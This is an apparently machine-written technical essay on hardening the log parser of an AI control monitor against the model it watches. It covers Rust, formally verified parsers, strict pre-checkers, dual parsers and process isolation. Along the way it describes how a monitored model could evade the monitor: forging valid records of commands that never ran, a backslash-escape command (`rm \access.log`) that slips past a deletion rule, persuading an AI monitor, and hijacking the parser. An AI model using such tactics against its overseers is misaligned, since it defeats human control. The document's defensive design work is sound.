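
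The main drawback is the space required. A record of the word "hello" takes up a kilobyte, and each byte of Chinese text takes up three bytes. Ten million records a day would need about 10 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

Even a complete format check can't establish that a record is true. A model that controls the harness can send a valid record of a harmless command that never ran. The text inside the record also has its own syntax. If a monitor rule interprets a shell command or a JSON tool request, the code that does so is a second parser and needs the same care. If an AI model reads the text, the text may include content meant to persuade that model, and no parser can prevent this.

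### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages such as Rust keep code within its own memory, and the best figures on their effect come from Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. Google describes this as a more than thousandfold reduction.

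Because this rate is based on a single flaw, chance alone could put the true figure as high as about 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to search it, and most of the large AI scans came after these figures. These factors may close some of the gap but seem unlikely to explain most of it.

Google estimated that new code has roughly three to seven times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. For memory flaws, the choice of language seems to matter far more than the age of the code. A builder can have both wide use and memory safety, because popular parsers are moving to memory-safe languages too. Vander Stoep notes that Chromium has replaced its parsers for JSON, PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions.

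Android's one near-miss was in CrabbyAVIF, which decodes images. The mistake was in "unsafe" Rust, the about 4 percent of the code where programmers may do things the compiler can't check. Operating systems need some unsafe code to communicate with hardware, but a parser for simple records doesn't. Its developer can set the compiler to reject unsafe code, though this doesn't cover the libraries the parser loads.

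A memory-safe language prevents nearly all takeovers through memory flaws, but the monitor can still crash. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, describes a Rust version of a Linux parser. The original reserved memory by counting the items in a message, then sometimes wrote more items than it had counted. In the Rust version, malformed input can make the program stop where the original would have written past the end of the reserved memory. Memory-safe programs can also run out of memory on well-formed input. Wallach's students found that Java's regular expression engine, a standard text-matching tool, did so on single strings longer than 10 kilobytes.

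Misreadings also remain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 historical logic bugs, which make a program give a wrong result without necessarily crashing. Eight came from image-png, an image library written in Rust. Android's figures suggest that Rust reduces other mistakes somewhat, since developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. That is a useful improvement, but far less than a thousandfold.

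### Parsers that come with a proof

Formal verification means proving that a program does what a written description requires on every possible input. For a parser, the programmer writes a description of the format, much like the table above but in a language that a computer can read. A tool turns the description into code and produces a proof about the code, which a separate program checks. The proof establishes that the code never touches memory outside the record and its own data, and that for every possible string of bytes *b*:

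the parser accepts *b* if and only if *b* matches the description

EverParse, from Microsoft Research, works this way and produces C code. Microsoft uses it in Hyper-V, the software that runs virtual machines in its Azure cloud, to check network messages from those machines. This resembles a monitor's situation because the host has to read data from machines that an attacker may control. Vest, from Carnegie Mellon University, produces verified parsers in Rust.

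Generating code from a description isn't enough without the proof. Cloudflare's leaking HTML parser also came from a generator, but nothing checked that the generated code stopped at the end of the page. Tools from SafeDocs focus more on safe output. Wallach reports that parsers from one of them, DaeDaLus, had read billions of documents in tests without an error. A companion tool, Talos, uses the same descriptions to create valid inputs, which a builder could use as seeds for fuzzing.

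A builder who prefers an existing library may now be able to get a proof for that too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Claude turned the libraries' fuzzing tests into statements about every input under 64 MB and proved them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No person could read that much, but a small program, Rocq's kernel, checked the proofs.

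The project also found bugs that fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and an image-decoder flaw that took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger. Claude repaired bugs before proving the code, so in those cases a monitor needs the repaired version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these proofs. They cover 239 entry points, but a monitor might call a library in some other way. They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use other processors, so a monitor would normally run a compiled version that the proofs don't cover. The proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or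 a failed internal check. A parser that returned a blank record for every input could pass. So these proofs address crashes and takeovers, while an EverParse-style proof also covers which records the parser accepts.

A proof about a parser's behavior holds regardless of who has read the code. The monitored model could test inputs on its own copy for years without finding one that breaks a proved property, because none exists. The company can therefore publish the parser to get more reviewers, or keep it private and lose little if it leaks. The proof doesn't depend on the parser's popularity either, because it covers inputs that no user has sent.

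### What a proof doesn't cover

A proof shows that the code matches the description, so if the description is wrong, the code will be wrong in exactly the same way. Suppose the author of the record format above forgot that a backslash needs its own code. The watched model runs this command:

`rm \access.log`

The shell, the program that carries out commands, ignores the backslash and deletes the file `access.log`. But `ac` is a valid pair of hexadecimal digits, so the monitor's parser reads `\ac` as the code for a single unusual character, followed by `cess.log`. A rule that looks for deletions of `access.log` finds nothing. The parser follows its description exactly, and its proof is still valid. Someone who can read the description could find this mistake without seeing the code.

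A proof may also cover less of a program than its users assume. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in the proof language Lean. One of its main theorems says that for any data *x* smaller than 1 GB:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

On its own, this theorem covers only files made by the program's own compressor, and an attacker would send a different kind of file. In the test, a Claude agent fuzzed the program about 106 million times and found no memory flaws in the program's own code, an excellent result for this sort of software. But nobody had proved anything about the part that opens archive files. That part read a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of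 gigabytes) crashed the program.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. When a program requested memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. For a request of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum was 2^64 + 23, which doesn't fit in a 64-bit number. The sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes but allowed the program to write far more. Any verified parser depends on some unverified code like this, though a parser that never requests memory depends on less of it.

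Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything. This is a serious problem for a browser. But if the format is just an 18-byte header and a block of text, several people and AI models can each read the whole description and try to break it, and they have a fair chance of finding most of the mistakes.

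A written rule is useful even without a formal proof. In the test on 21 logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule the code should have followed. With another method, in which the model writes an informal argument that the code is correct, supplying the rule raised the number from 8 to 21. A complete description would probably help somewhat less, because the researchers gave the model only the rule that each bug broke, which partly revealed where to look.

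### A strict checker in front of a tested library

If the records have to stay in a more complicated format, perhaps because other tools at the company need JSON, the builder can put a small, strict checker in front of a vetted library. The library still does the full parsing, but only on input that the checker has accepted.

WhatsApp has used this arrangement on a very large scale. In 2015, researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of flaws in Android that let a malicious video take over a phone. WhatsApp couldn't repair Android, but it had its own library for formatting MP4 videos. According to Meta (2026), which owns WhatsApp, engineers adapted the library to detect files that broke the MP4 standard and might trigger flaws in the phone's own software. This protected users much faster than waiting for them to update their phones would have.

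WhatsApp's checker was itself a parser written in C++, and it automatically read files from strangers. WhatsApp therefore built a second version in Rust alongside the first and used fuzzing to compare the two. Nkhwashu (2026), in *WhatsApp beefs up security with 'strict account settings'*, reports that about 90,000 lines of Rust replaced 160,000 lines of C++. The Rust version is still large because WhatsApp has to accept whatever media its users send. A monitor reads records from a harness that the same company controls, so its checker can be hundreds of times shorter.

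For JSON records, the checker might require the same four keys in the same order, plain ASCII text, short numbers and no nesting. Wallach's list of past flaws in cJSON includes one triggered by a string that ended in a backslash and another by a very large number. A checker this strict would have blocked both, even before anyone knew about them. A model with the library's source can still look for flaws, but it can exploit only those that a short, plain record can trigger. In the earlier calculation, the checker moves a large library closer to the row with few reachable features.

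The checker and the library might still read the same record differently. To reduce this risk, the checker can write a new record from the values it read and pass that on instead of the original bytes. Smooks (2021), a data-processing project, proposes that filters between networks parse and reassemble data in this way. Smooks also argues that a filter's source code should be open to detailed evaluation, and this design does not require the company to keep it secret.

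The UK National Cyber Security Centre has a pattern for safely importing data, described in *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, which sells tools of this kind. Software first transforms a complex file into a simple one. A verifier, which can be a hardware device, then checks the simple version's form and meaning. An attacker may be able to take over the transformer, since it has to read the dangerous original, but the verifier checks its output either way. In an AI monitor, the harness could do the transformation on the watched model's side of the one-way link, with the verifier on the other side. The verifier would block complex records from a compromised harness, though false records in the simple format could still get through.

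Governments already write acceptance rules of this sort. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, gives examples such as numeric fields that contain only numbers, defined character sets and limits on length. On classified systems, agencies must check everything that passes through a content filter and block whatever fails. A better model for monitors is the Australian government's control ISM-1778, which covers data that people import by hand and requires agencies to quarantine failed data until someone has reviewed it. Monitors need more than blocking because a rejected record may be the evidence the monitor is meant to find.

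A builder can also run two different parsers on every record and raise an alarm if their outputs differ. Lean's proof checker has a similar safeguard. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the checker exist in several programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If two parsers each misread one hostile record in 1,000 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would misread only one in a million. But programmers working independently tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Two parsers written by the same AI model may share even more mistakes, and comparing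 them won't reveal an error in the specification they both follow. With ordinary JSON, the comparison would also raise false alarms, because popular parsers disagree about plenty of valid input. The comparison probably works best with a strict format, where any disagreement means that one of the parsers has a bug.

### Containing a failure

Even a parser that has been proved correct relies on some unproved code, so the builder should plan for a failure. The parser can run as a separate process that can only receive one record and return its fields, with no network connection, no access to files and fixed limits on memory and time. An attacker who takes over that process can't read the monitor's secrets or switch off its alarms.

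Even when the parser is contained, an attacker who takes it over can still choose what it returns, and could make it report harmless commands from then on. Starting a fresh process for each record limits the damage to that record. If starting a process takes a millisecond, 10 million records a day need less than three hours of processor time. This separation still depends on the operating system, and the October scan of Linux showed how vulnerable that can be. Running the parser on a separate computer would give stronger protection.

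The monitor should also save the raw bytes before anything parses them. With fixed-length records, the code that saves them only has to copy 1,024 bytes at a time, without interpreting them. If someone later finds a flaw in the parser, the company can fix it and read the old records again, which may correct earlier misreadings. The parser must not be able to change the saved copy.

Every crash should raise an alarm, and so should every record that exceeds its time or memory limit. The monitor can then quarantine the record and continue with the next one, so it doesn't crash on the same record again. The alarm has to include the cause. In Android's near-miss, a protective feature turned a silent memory overwrite into a visible crash, but the crash report didn't make clear that an overflow was responsible, which slowed the response.

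Treating every crash as a possible attack takes a lot of reviewers' time if ordinary errors also cause crashes. Suppose the monitor reads 10 million records a day and the parser crashes by accident once in a million records. Reviewers get 10 alarms a day, which take five hours to check at half an hour each. If the parser crashes once in 100,000 records, they get 100 alarms and 50 hours of work a day, which is full-time work for six people. At that rate, if the model attacks once a year, about one alarm in 36,500 comes from an attack, and the reviewers will probably have stopped paying attention long before it arrives.

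Pausing a session whenever one of its records crashes the parser would interrupt useful work after accidental crashes and reveal to the model that something happened. It's better to make accidental crashes rare. Many crashes usually share one cause, so software can replay each quarantined record in an isolated copy of the parser and group the crashes by where in the code they occur. Reviewers then investigate each group once, and fixing the flaw stops all the crashes in that group.

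Each accidental cause of rejections that the team removes makes the next alarm more likely to be worth a person's time. For example, the rule that time never goes backwards would reject a record whenever the harness's computer set its clock back by a second. The builder could avoid this by having the harness count milliseconds since it started.
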